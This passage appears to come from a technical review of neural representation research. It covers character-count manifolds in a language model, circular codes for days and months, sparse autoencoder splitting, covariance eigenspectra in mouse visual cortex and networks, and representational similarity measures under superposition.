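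Wider tuning curves in the first layer make those in the second smoother, so fewer estimates are far from the true value, but the rest are less precise. At the width that best balances these two effects, the error falls exponentially with the number of neurons in the second layer, and the code doesn't need carefully chosen periods. Recordings from the motor cortex of monkeys, where many neurons have complex tuning curves, suggested a code of this kind.

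As a position changes, the activity of a population traces a curve through the space of possible patterns. The trade-off arises because a longer curve separates neighbouring positions better, but in a limited space it has to bend back on itself, which brings distant positions close together. If the noise is independent and equal across neurons, J is the squared speed at which activity moves along the curve as the position changes, divided by the noise variance. Rotating the axes changes the tuning curves but not this speed. The axes of a transformer's residual stream are arbitrary, so it is better to study the curve there than the tuning of individual coordinates.

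### Counting characters in a language model

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied such a curve in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model can predict when a line will end in text with a fixed line width. To do this, it must estimate how many characters the line already contains, although its input tokens carry no information about their length.

The researchers wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and looked for latents whose average activity varied with the character count. They used a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE whose latents describe several layers at once. Ten of its ten million latents had smooth tuning curves for the count. For example, one was active between about 35 and 55 characters, and another between about 45 and 65. Latents for higher counts covered wider ranges, as in the brain's representations of number. Usually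 two or three were active at a time.

The model's average activity at each count from 1 to 150 formed a twisting curve, or manifold, and six dimensions captured 95 percent of its variance. Reconstructions from the ten latents followed the curve closely, with slight kinks near the latents' directions.

Although a linear probe after an early layer could account for 98.5 percent of the variance in the count, representing the count along a single direction would have two drawbacks. The line would have to be very long to keep 150 counts distinguishable, and a later neuron could use a threshold to select all counts above 40 but not only those between 40 and 50. If the counts lie on a curve, the neuron can select a limited range.

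A curve also makes it easier to compare the count with the line width. Attention compares vectors by their dot products. For two numbers on straight lines, the dot product is their product, which does not indicate whether they are close. Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that rotate the curve for the count until each count lines up with a slightly larger line width. The largest similarity between the count directions and the line-width directions is about 0.25 before the rotation and close to 1 after it. One head responds similarly when 5 or 17 characters remain, but other heads with different offsets resolve the ambiguity, much as additional modules do for grid cells.

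Two interventions support this account. Removing the six-dimensional subspace substantially increased the model's prediction error only when the next token was a line break. The researchers also took a line with 42 characters and replaced the average activity for that count with the average for other counts. This changed whether the model predicted a line break, even when they replaced activity only within the six-dimensional subspace.

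Six dimensions are too few for the vectors of all distant counts to be at right angles. As the difference between two counts grows, the similarity of their vectors falls below zero and then rises again. Gurnee and colleagues call this pattern ringing and describe it as a form of interference, here between values of the same quantity.

### Periodic codes for numbers

Some representations of numbers are more like grid cells. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) reports that Gould and colleagues found features in language models that each respond to all numbers with a particular remainder after division by 10. One such feature would be active for 7, 17 and 27. Small networks trained on modular addition often place numbers around a circle, which turns addition into rotation. Modulo 12, for example, 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at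 150 degrees. Their sum, 420 degrees, is the same angle as 60 degrees, which represents 2.

Gurnee and colleagues describe work by Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), who found that language models arrange numbers in a helix and use it to add. A helix combines a circle with a straight line. The line distinguishes 7 from 17 even if they are at the same point on the circle, so a model with this representation doesn't need several periods to tell them apart.

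### Circles for days and months

Engels and colleagues searched for representations that need more than one dimension. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into parts that are independent or never active together. To find candidates, they grouped SAE latents with similar directions, reconstructed the activity from one group at a time, and looked at the shape of the result. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each lay in order around a circle. They also found circles for days and months in Mistral 7B.

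They then tested whether models use the circles by asking questions such as which day is two days from Monday. Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 questions about days and 125 of 144 about months, while Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 and 143. They trained a probe to locate the starting day or month on a circle, moved the activity at its token to the point for a different day or month, and set the rest of that token's activity to its average over all questions. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's entire activity at that token, so the circle alone was nearly enough to specify the starting day or month.

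This does not show that the models add by rotating. GPT-2 also has circles, but it correctly answered only 8 questions about days and 10 about months. Feucht and colleagues (2026) found that a model can have a circular representation without using it for the calculation, as Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) point out in *Spokes, not a Ring*.

It is unclear whether the points between two days mean anything. Engels and colleagues found that in Mistral 7B, "very early" moved a day's representation towards the previous day and "very late" moved it towards the next, as if the circle represented continuous time. Gupta and colleagues found similar shifts in Llama-3.1-8B, but clock times moved a day's representation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts about as large as those from clock times.

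They also had the model predict the hour of an event, such as a train leaving on Wednesday. Moving the activity halfway towards a neighbouring day changed the prediction by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large move along a direction outside the plane of the circle that separates early from late changed it by one to two hours. The model therefore represents the time of day mainly in directions outside that plane.

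Nothing else they tried filled the gaps between days either:

- When a sentence was uncertain between two days, the activity moved towards the centre of the circle along one day's direction, instead of moving around the circle towards the other day.
- In excerpts from web pages, the context shifted all seven days together. After the researchers subtracted this common shift, the activity formed seven clusters.
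- When they moved the activity around the circle in equal steps in an early layer, the model's response changed slowly near each day and quickly in between.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the days behave more like seven separate states than like points on a continuous ring. The slow response near each day resembles the plateaus described in the section on noise, though they caution that nobody fully understands what causes those plateaus. They studied only the days of the week, which are already separate items, so a continuous quantity such as colour could behave differently.

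### One quantity, many latents

An SAE represents activity as a sum of a few directions with nonnegative coefficients, so it has to divide a curve into pieces. Four latents at right angles are enough to reproduce every point on a circle of radius 1. A point at 45 degrees then needs two latents with coefficients of 0.71 each, a total of 1.41, while a single latent pointing directly at it would need a coefficient of only 1. Averaged over the circle, the total is 1.27 with four evenly spaced latents, 1.05 with eight and 1.006 with 24. A penalty on the total therefore favors additional latents, even though the activity has only two dimensions.

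In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained SAEs on a circle and found that adding latents kept lowering the loss until there were dozens of them. They worried that an SAE might subdivide common quantities instead of learning rarer features. In one simulation with a single such quantity, an SAE with 100 million latents learned only 3 million features.

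Whether this happens in practice depends on the shape of the representation. When the distance from the centre also varied, the SAEs stopped subdividing early. Michaud and colleagues leave open which case real networks resemble. For the character count, Gurnee and colleagues found similar tuning curves in dictionaries of three sizes, so larger dictionaries did not divide the count into ever smaller ranges. But they also found three latents for roughly the same range of counts that responded differently to line width. One was active at all widths, another responded more strongly to wide lines, and the third was most active near the end of a line. The last two had mixed selectivity for count and width, in the sense used in the previous section.

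Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways an SAE can represent a curved shape in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*. A small group of latents can span the whole shape and be active together, or each latent can cover part of it. They found that SAEs mix the two in practice, with many redundant latents that are only partly selective. This suggests another reason two SAEs can learn different latents from the same network. Four latents at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees describe a circle as well as four at 45, 135, 225 and 315 degrees, so neither set is more correct.

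A latent that is active between 35 and 55 characters represents a range of positions in the line, rather than a separate concept or a mixture of unrelated ones. It can easily look like a mixture, because the texts that activate it may have nothing else in common. Gurnee and colleagues first saw dozens of latents that seemed vaguely related to line breaks, and worked out what they represented only by testing them on text with controlled line widths. A grid-like neuron is even easier to misinterpret. Each neuron in the ring of 7 responds to 15 scattered positions out of 105, and someone who did not know about the period might think it had 15 unrelated meanings.

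The number of effective features described earlier would also be too high here, because it would include the ten character-count latents as separate features, although they all represent one quantity.

A researcher can test whether a neuron or latent is tuned to part of a range by varying the suspected quantity while keeping the rest of the input fixed. A smooth tuning curve is not enough, because one can draw a smooth curve through any points. Intermediate values should also occur in real inputs and have intermediate effects on the output. The weekday circle in Llama-3.1-8B failed these tests, so a latent for Monday may represent only that day rather than part of a continuous range.

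## What the covariance spectrum and random projections show

The tests in the previous section start from a guess about what a neuron or latent represents. Marshall and Kirchner instead measure how the variance of a whole layer's activity divides among different directions, which requires no such guess. Neuroscientists developed this approach for recordings of thousands of neurons, and Marshall and Kirchner use it to estimate how redundant a layer's code is.

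### From activity to a spectrum

To compute a spectrum, we record the activity of m neurons for many inputs and subtract each neuron's average. The covariance of two neurons is the average product of their remaining values. It is positive if the neurons tend to rise and fall together, and zero if they are uncorrelated. The covariances of all pairs form an m-by-m matrix.

The eigenvectors of this matrix are the principal components. The first is the direction in which activity varies most, the second is the direction at right angles to the first in which it varies most, and so on. The eigenvalues are the variances along these directions. Listed from largest to smallest, they form the eigenspectrum.

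Take two neurons that each have a variance of 1. If their correlation is 0.8, the variance is 1.8 along the direction in which both rise together and 0.2 along the direction in which one rises as the other falls. If they are uncorrelated, both variances are 1 and the spectrum is flat. If one neuron copies the other, the variances are 2 and 0.

In large populations, the variance of the i-th component often falls roughly as a power law,

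λᵢ = c × i^(−α),

where c is a constant. A larger α means a steeper spectrum. For a layer with 1,000 components:

| α | Variance of component 100, relative to the first | Share of variance in the first ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 8% |
| 1 | 0.01 | 39% |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 94% |

Not every spectrum follows a power law. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* (2024) explains that exponential decay would mean that a limited number of dimensions holds most of the variance. If the spectrum falls slowly as a power law, the number of dimensions that hold variance may be limited only by the number of neurons.

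### Ten thousand neurons in the mouse

In 2019, Carsen Stringer and colleagues measured the covariance spectrum of neural activity in mouse V1. They recorded about 10,000 neurons at a time while awake mice viewed 2,800 natural images, each shown twice.

The repetition was necessary because a neuron's response to the same image varies, and this noise has its own covariance. Suppose the images contribute a variance of 1 to a component and the noise contributes 4, so the ordinary variance is 5. If we multiply the first response to each image by the second, the average product is only 1, because independent noise averages out. Stringer and colleagues applied this to each principal component, a method called cross-validated PCA (cvPCA).

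The researchers found a power law with α close to 1. It persisted when they whitened the images (removed the correlations between pixels), which suggests that it doesn't simply result from the power-law spectrum of natural images.

Stringer and colleagues explained the exponent as a compromise. A flat spectrum makes the most efficient use of the available dimensions, but it also lets tiny changes in the image cause large changes in activity. They proved that if stimuli vary in d dimensions and activity is a smooth (differentiable) function of the stimulus, the spectrum must fall faster than a power law with the exponent

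1 + 2/d.

We can see where this number comes from by considering a stimulus that is an angle, so that d = 1. If the neurons' tuning curves are copies of one another, shifted evenly around the circle, the principal components are waves around the circle with one peak, two peaks and so on. For the same variance, a wave with k peaks changes k times as fast with the angle as a wave with one peak, so it contributes k² times as much to the squared speed of the activity. The number of peaks is proportional to the component's position i in the spectrum, so the total squared speed is proportional to the sum of i² × i^(−α). With infinitely many components, this sum is finite only if α is above 3.

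In d dimensions, there are about kᵈ waves with up to k peaks in each direction, so component i has about i^(1/d) peaks. The sum of i^(2/d) × i^(−α) is finite only if α is above 1 + 2/d.

Natural images vary in so many ways that the threshold is close to 1. It is 1.25 for images that vary in eight dimensions, 1.5 for images that vary in four, and 3 for gratings that differ only in direction. Stringer and colleagues tested the prediction with gratings and simplified versions of the natural images. The exponent was larger for stimuli with fewer dimensions, as the theorem requires.

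Under the theorem, a smooth code must have a steep spectrum, but the converse does not hold. For example, a layer with a single on-off neuron that switches at 180 degrees has only one nonzero variance, so its spectrum drops to zero after the first component, yet its activity jumps. The theorem also concerns the limit of infinitely many neurons. The sum is finite in any finite recording, so the researchers have to extrapolate from the components they can measure.

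The number of dimensions researchers can measure depends on the stimuli. *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions*, a reanalysis of these recordings, found about 30 dimensions for sets of 32 images or gratings and on the order of 1,000 for the 2,800 images. A set of 32 average responses cannot span more than 31 dimensions, so the lower estimate reflects the number of stimuli as much as the brain's activity.

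### A reanalysis of the recordings

Pospisil and Pillow (2024), in *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, argue that cvPCA gives biased results. The method finds directions from the noisy responses and then measures the signal along them. Noise can tilt these directions away from those in which the signal varies most, which makes the estimated variances wrong. In simulations based on the mouse data, cvPCA consistently underestimated α. Stringer and colleagues had recovered the correct exponent in their own simulations, so the size of the bias seems to depend on how one simulates the noise.

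Pospisil and Pillow's method first uses two noisy repetitions to get unbiased estimates of the average of the eigenvalues, of their squares, of their cubes and so on. It then looks for a spectrum that would produce these averages, without estimating individual components.

No single power law fitted the seven mouse recordings well. A broken power law fitted much better, with an exponent of about 0.5 for the first ten components and about 1.2 for the rest. cvPCA gave an average exponent of 1.01 for the same recordings.

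Whether this makes the code higher- or lower-dimensional depends on the measure. Under the broken power law, 357 components account for 75 percent of the variance, compared with 902 for a power law with α = 1. But the participation ratio, defined as

(Σᵢ λᵢ)² / Σᵢ λᵢ²,

is 1.68 times as high. This ratio is m times the sparseness measure *a* from earlier, with variances in place of firing rates. The largest variances dominate it, so ten large components of similar size raise it even if the rest of the spectrum is steep.

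An exponent of 1.2 is still compatible with a smooth code for natural images, but not with the claim that V1 is as efficient as smoothness allows, because the code could have a flatter spectrum and still be smooth. Pospisil and Pillow suggest that noise might explain the spectrum's shape without a smoothness constraint. In an older theory by Atick and Redlich, the most efficient linear code has a flat spectrum when its inputs are nearly noiseless and a steep one when they are noisy.

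The first ten components were also more reliable than single neurons, with a signal-to-noise ratio that was on average 7.7 times that of a typical neuron. The journal version, *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* (2025), adds that models of V1 predicted the dominant components more than 25 percent better than they predicted single neurons. So even in V1, where researchers have studied single neurons for decades, some directions that combine many neurons are easier to characterise than single neurons.

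Other choices in the analysis also affect the estimates. *A critical initialization for biological neural networks* reports that splitting a recording into training and test periods inflated the estimated exponents. The paper instead used the covariance between two separate halves of the neurons, so that noise in single neurons would not contribute. Small differences between published values of α may therefore reflect differences in method.

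### Spectra in an image network

Marshall and Kirchner examined an autoencoder, a network trained to compress images and reconstruct them. Its encoder was a ResNet-18 already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They fitted a power law to components 10 to 50 of each layer's activity. They write the exponent as a negative number, but this report writes α as positive to match the mouse recordings.

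The early layers had an α slightly above 1, similar to that of natural images. α fell below 1 in the middle layers and rose again in the last ones. Marshall and Kirchner conclude that the code is more redundant near the beginning and end of the network than in the middle. They acknowledge that the spectra of the last layers deviate strongly from a power law, so a single exponent is only a rough description of them.

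Their account of the training is inconsistent. The main text describes an autoencoder trained on ImageNet without dropout, while the methods section describes training on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, with a dropout rate of 0.2. The reference to ImageNet may come from the encoder's earlier training. The inconsistency about dropout matters more because their next experiment tests how dropout changes the spectrum.

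In that experiment, higher dropout rates generally made the spectrum steeper. At a rate of 0.2, α stayed close to 1 throughout the network. In the middle and late layers, especially at higher dropout rates, the spectrum began to resemble a step, with a group of large variances followed by a sharp drop. Marshall and Kirchner interpret the step as a sign of an error-correcting code. For example, the earlier code that stores ten values in 15 neurons has ten positive variances and five that are zero.

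A step in the covariance spectrum shows that some neurons are nearly weighted sums of others, but a code can correct errors without this property. The Hamming code, for example, represents a four-bit message with seven on-off neurons. Four hold the message, and each of the other three is assigned a different set of three message neurons and is active when an odd number of them are active. A decoder can correct an error in any one neuron. If all messages are equally likely, every neuron is active half the time and every pair is uncorrelated, so the spectrum is perfectly flat.

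The earlier code with three copies of each of four neurons also corrects any single flip, but its spectrum is the opposite of the Hamming code's, with four variances of 3/4 and eight of zero. Coding theorists call both codes linear, but the Hamming code's sums are exclusive-or operations, which a covariance matrix does not detect.

The steeper spectra under dropout are therefore consistent with the kind of redundancy that weighted sums can express, but they don't establish that later layers use it to correct errors. The network might represent fewer features under dropout, as some small networks did in the experiments described earlier, which would also concentrate its variance in fewer components.

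### How much capacity a steep spectrum costs

Marshall and Kirchner also use α to estimate a layer's capacity. If C is the capacity of a layer with a flat spectrum, they put the capacity of a layer with exponent α at about

C − αm log₂(m/e),

where e ≈ 2.718. The reasoning is that a component with a narrower range has fewer distinguishable levels, and each halving of the range costs one bit.

But their derivation uses the variance where it should use the standard deviation, which is proportional to the range. Halving the range divides the variance by four. If the variance of component i is smaller than the first by a factor of i^α, its range is smaller by only i^(α/2), and it loses (α/2) log₂ i bits instead of α log₂ i. The total loss is therefore half as large, and the formula should be

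C − (α/2) m log₂(m/e).

For 1,000 neurons with 8 bits each and α = 1, the original formula subtracts 8,523 bits from 8,000, leaving a negative capacity. The corrected formula subtracts 4,262 bits, leaving 3,738 bits.

Even the corrected formula fails for steep spectra. With α = 2, it again subtracts 8,523 bits, because it counts every component after the 256th as a negative number of bits. Those components vary by less than one distinguishable step, so they should count as zero. The first 256 components can hold about 364 bits.

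These figures are also only upper limits on what a layer with a given spectrum could carry. In the local code for sixteen coloured shapes, fifteen of the sixteen components have equal variance and the last has none, so by this method the layer would have lost almost no capacity. But it carries only 4 of a possible 16 bits, because it uses so few of the available patterns.

### A dot moving in a circle

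Marshall and Kirchner suspected that a more redundant code would be easier to read with a linear decoder. To investigate this, they showed the autoencoder a sequence of images of a dot moving in a circle. They projected each layer's activity onto three random directions, which turned the sequence into a curve in three dimensions, and repeated this with 1,000 random projections.

The curves were jagged in early layers but smoother in later ones, where they recovered some of the dot's circular path. Marshall and Kirchner measure smoothness with a quantity they call the action, which is half the squared speed of the curve added up over time. By their account, the action should be finite if α is above 1 and grow without limit if α is below 1, and they report that the curves changed from jagged to smooth near α = 1.

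The derivation doesn't support this account, because it replaces the squared speed with the squared distance from the average and so calculates a variance. Their code adds up the squared steps between successive images, which is closer to the original definition. The two quantities can be very different. Suppose one pair of neurons responds to a dot at angle θ with the activity (cos θ, sin θ), and another pair responds with (cos 10θ, sin 10θ). Each neuron has a variance of 1/2, so both pairs have the same spectrum, and no formula that contains only the variances can distinguish them. But the second pair's activity goes round its circle ten times while the dot goes round once, so its squared speed is 100 times as high.

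A real layer has a finite number of components, so its total variance does not behave as described either. If there are 1,000 components and the first has a variance of 1, the total is 23.7 for α = 0.7, 7.5 for α = 1 and 3.5 for α = 1.3, with no sudden change at α = 1.

The threshold of 1 is also wrong for this stimulus. A dot on a circle varies only in its angle, a single dimension, so by Stringer and colleagues' theorem a smooth code requires an exponent above 3. That exponent would have to come from the layer's responses to the dot, but Marshall and Kirchner fitted α to responses to natural images, and the two spectra may differ.

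A ReLU network cannot produce a discontinuous curve from a continuously changing image, because weighted sums and ReLUs are continuous. The curves might look jagged because the dot moved too far between images, or because its sharp edges made pixels switch abruptly. Early layers of an image network contain neurons that each respond to a small region, so a small dot may activate almost entirely different neurons in successive images. Neurons in later layers respond to larger regions, and many of them will stay active as the dot moves. This could explain why the later layers had smoother curves, even if the layers did not differ in redundancy. It would also explain why the early layers had jagged curves although their α was slightly above 1.

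One could test this by using more images for the same circle. If the activity changes smoothly, doubling the number of images halves each step, so the sum of the squared steps also halves. If successive images produce unrelated activity, each step stays the same size and the sum doubles. One would also have to compare layers whose neurons respond to regions of similar size.

The experiments do support the more limited observation that random projections accounted for more of the input's variance in later layers and at higher dropout rates. Smoother curves also generally accounted for more variance than jagged ones. Some correlation between smoothness and variance accounted for is expected, because a projection that follows the dot's coordinates exactly must be as smooth as the dot's path.

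### Random projections of a language model

Marshall and Kirchner then measured α in GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019. It was at or below 1 at every depth they measured, which means that the variance of the model's activity is spread over many components. They take an α this low to mean that random projections of the activity have unlimited variance, though that cannot be literally true of a finite layer.

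To find out whether random projections can nevertheless be meaningful, they used a method that Bills and colleagues had developed for single neurons. It resembles the scoring of SAE latents described earlier. GPT-4 explains what activates a neuron, and another language model uses the explanation to predict the neuron's activity on new texts. The explanation score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activity. The same procedure works for a random projection, which is a weighted sum of the activities of all the neurons in a layer.

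The average score for single neurons was fairly high in the first layers, fell until about two thirds of the way through the network, and then rose again. The scores for random projections followed the opposite pattern and were high in the layers where single neurons scored low. Marshall and Kirchner suggest that the two methods may complement each other.

The comparison has two weaknesses. The single-neuron scores came from Bills and colleagues, but the scores for random projections were computed with a different model making the predictions. A different model could shift all the scores up or down, though it would not obviously reverse their pattern across layers. Also, according to the published description of the code, the random projections were the ten with the highest activity from each layer, not an ordinary random sample. A fair test would use the same predicting model and the same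 selection method for neurons and projections.

If the result holds up, it suggests that individual neurons in the middle layers of GPT-2 XL are no better as units of explanation than arbitrary combinations of neurons. It would not show that random projections correspond to features the model uses. Near-random dictionaries also scored well in the sparse autoencoder experiments.

### Is there a best exponent?

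If brains use an α near 1 because it balances efficiency and robustness, good artificial networks might do the same. Marshall and Kirchner hypothesise that sufficiently large networks will reach this balance. They mention earlier work in which networks with steeper spectra were more robust to adversarial examples.

In *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* (2022), Kong and colleagues estimated an exponent close to 1 for macaque V1 and found that more robust networks matched its spectrum better. However, they analysed existing recordings of only 166 neurons and cautioned that the estimate might not have converged. They also used cvPCA, so Pospisil and Pillow's criticism may apply to their estimate too.

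*Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* (2026) examines the hidden layers of networks trained to predict the responses of mouse V1 neurons. Across architectures, networks with a lower α, and so a flatter spectrum, tended to predict the neurons better (correlation −0.81). The flatter spectra were also closer to the one reported for the mouse. The architectures differ in many other ways, so the correlation does not show that flattening a network's spectrum would improve its predictions. In earlier work that the paper cites, such networks predicted single neurons well but did not reproduce the population's spectrum.

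Robustness to adversarial examples and the ability to predict mouse neurons are different goals, so these results are compatible. But the results give no reason to expect one exponent to be best for every network. Also, α doesn't determine how sensitive a layer is to small changes, since the two pairs of neurons in the moving-dot example have identical spectra but very different sensitivity.

### Features that leave no trace in the spectrum

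The spectrum's most important limitation for studying polysemantic neurons is that it does not depend on the choice of axes. Rotating a layer's activity rotates the principal components but leaves their variances unchanged. The two codes in the rotation example at the start therefore have the same spectrum, although only one has polysemantic neurons. So no quantity calculated from the spectrum alone can measure how polysemantic a layer's neurons are.

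The spectrum does not reveal the number of features either. Suppose that 100 neurons represent n independent features, each with variance 1, along evenly spread directions of length 1. Every principal component then has variance n/100. With 100 features, the directions are at right angles, so the features do not interfere, and every component has variance 1. With 1,000 features, two directions typically overlap by about 0.095, and every component has variance 10. Both spectra are flat and differ only in height, and that difference would disappear if each of the 1,000 features had variance 0.1.

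The three colours in two neurons are a smaller example. If the colours vary independently with equal variance, the spectrum is flat, just as it would be for two colours with a neuron each. A flat spectrum therefore shows that the layer uses all its dimensions equally, but not whether it represents a few features separately or many in superposition.

Other methods may still distinguish the two cases. When features are rarely active, their activity tends to lie along particular lines, as described in the earlier section on sparse coding. Those lines affect the shape of the distribution but not necessarily its variances. Sparse coding uses this structure, whereas principal components depend only on the covariance.

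A power law can also arise because some features are rarer than others, as is presumably the case for most features of language. For example, a layer could have 1,000 independent on-off features, each with its own neuron, where the i-th feature is active with probability 0.1/i. The variance of a rarely active neuron is almost equal to its probability of being active, so α is close to 1, even though no neuron in this layer copies another or is polysemantic.

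*Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* points out that two people's brains, too, could have the same spectrum but use different dimensions to represent images. The study therefore also examined the variance that people share when they view the same images.

### Comparing two networks

Researchers often compare two networks by checking whether inputs that produce similar activity in one also do so in the other. In representational similarity analysis (RSA), they calculate how similar the activity is for every pair of inputs in each network, then correlate the two lists of similarities. Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) is closely related. Neither method depends on the choice of axes, but both use more information than the covariance spectrum.

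Liu and colleagues analysed what these methods measure when networks are in superposition. If the activity is h = Wz, where z contains the feature values and the columns of W are the feature directions, the similarity of two inputs z and z′ is their dot product

h · h′ = zᵀGz′, with G = WᵀW.

The matrix G contains the overlaps between all pairs of feature directions. Two inputs that have no features in common can therefore look similar if their features have overlapping directions. Liu and colleagues prove that, for independent features with equal variance and a large number of inputs, the RSA and CKA scores of networks A and B both approach

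Tr(G_A G_B) / √(Tr(G_A²) × Tr(G_B²)),

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The feature values no longer appear in the formula. Even if both networks represent exactly the same features, their score depends on whether the same features overlap in both.

The formula separates the two codes with flat spectra. If two networks each represent the same 100 features along perpendicular directions in 100 neurons, G is the same in both and the score is 1, however their neurons are rotated. If they each represent the same 1,000 features along evenly spread but unrelated directions, the expected score is only about 0.1. (Random directions, which are less even, gave 0.09 in the earlier example.)

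A low score can also mean that the networks represent different features, so it does not prove superposition. Because compression lowers the score too, a pair of networks that shares fewer features can score higher than a pair that shares more. Suppose two 200-neuron networks each represent 1,000 features and share 700 of them. If the feature directions are evenly spread, their expected score is about 0.14, compared with 0.1 for two 100-neuron networks that share all 1,000. Liu and colleagues found such reversals in simulations where the networks shared between 70 and 100 percent of their features.

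If superposition lowers the scores, recovering the features should raise them. Liu and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 1,024 features, of which 32 or 64 were active at a time. When they trained a decoder with access to the true features, the alignment between one network's recovered features and the other's activity stayed close to 1, as long as there were at least about k ln(n/k) neurons. SAEs trained only on the activity scored slightly lower, but still much higher than the activity itself.

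Their result for pretrained image models comes from comparing layers of DINO and CLIP models on 50,000 photographs. In most of the 1,260 comparisons, one layer's SAE latents predicted the other layer's activity better than the first layer's own activity did. The paper's abstract also mentions language models, but according to its limitations section, the experiments covered only image models.

This result is hard to interpret because the latents might have had an advantage even if neither model used superposition. They trained the SAEs jointly for each pair of layers, partly to reconstruct each layer's activity from the other layer's latents. The latents were therefore trained on the same task that the comparison measures, although the test used separate images. The linear prediction could also use twice as many latents as neurons, and the latents were nonlinear functions of the activity.

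One control would be to replace the sparse latents with the same number of dense nonlinear units, trained on the same objective. If the sparse latents still gave better predictions, sparsity would be a more likely reason for the improvement. Training each SAE only on its own layer would remove the other difficulty. But two independently trained SAEs can divide the same activity into different latents, so their scores could be low even when the networks represent the same features.
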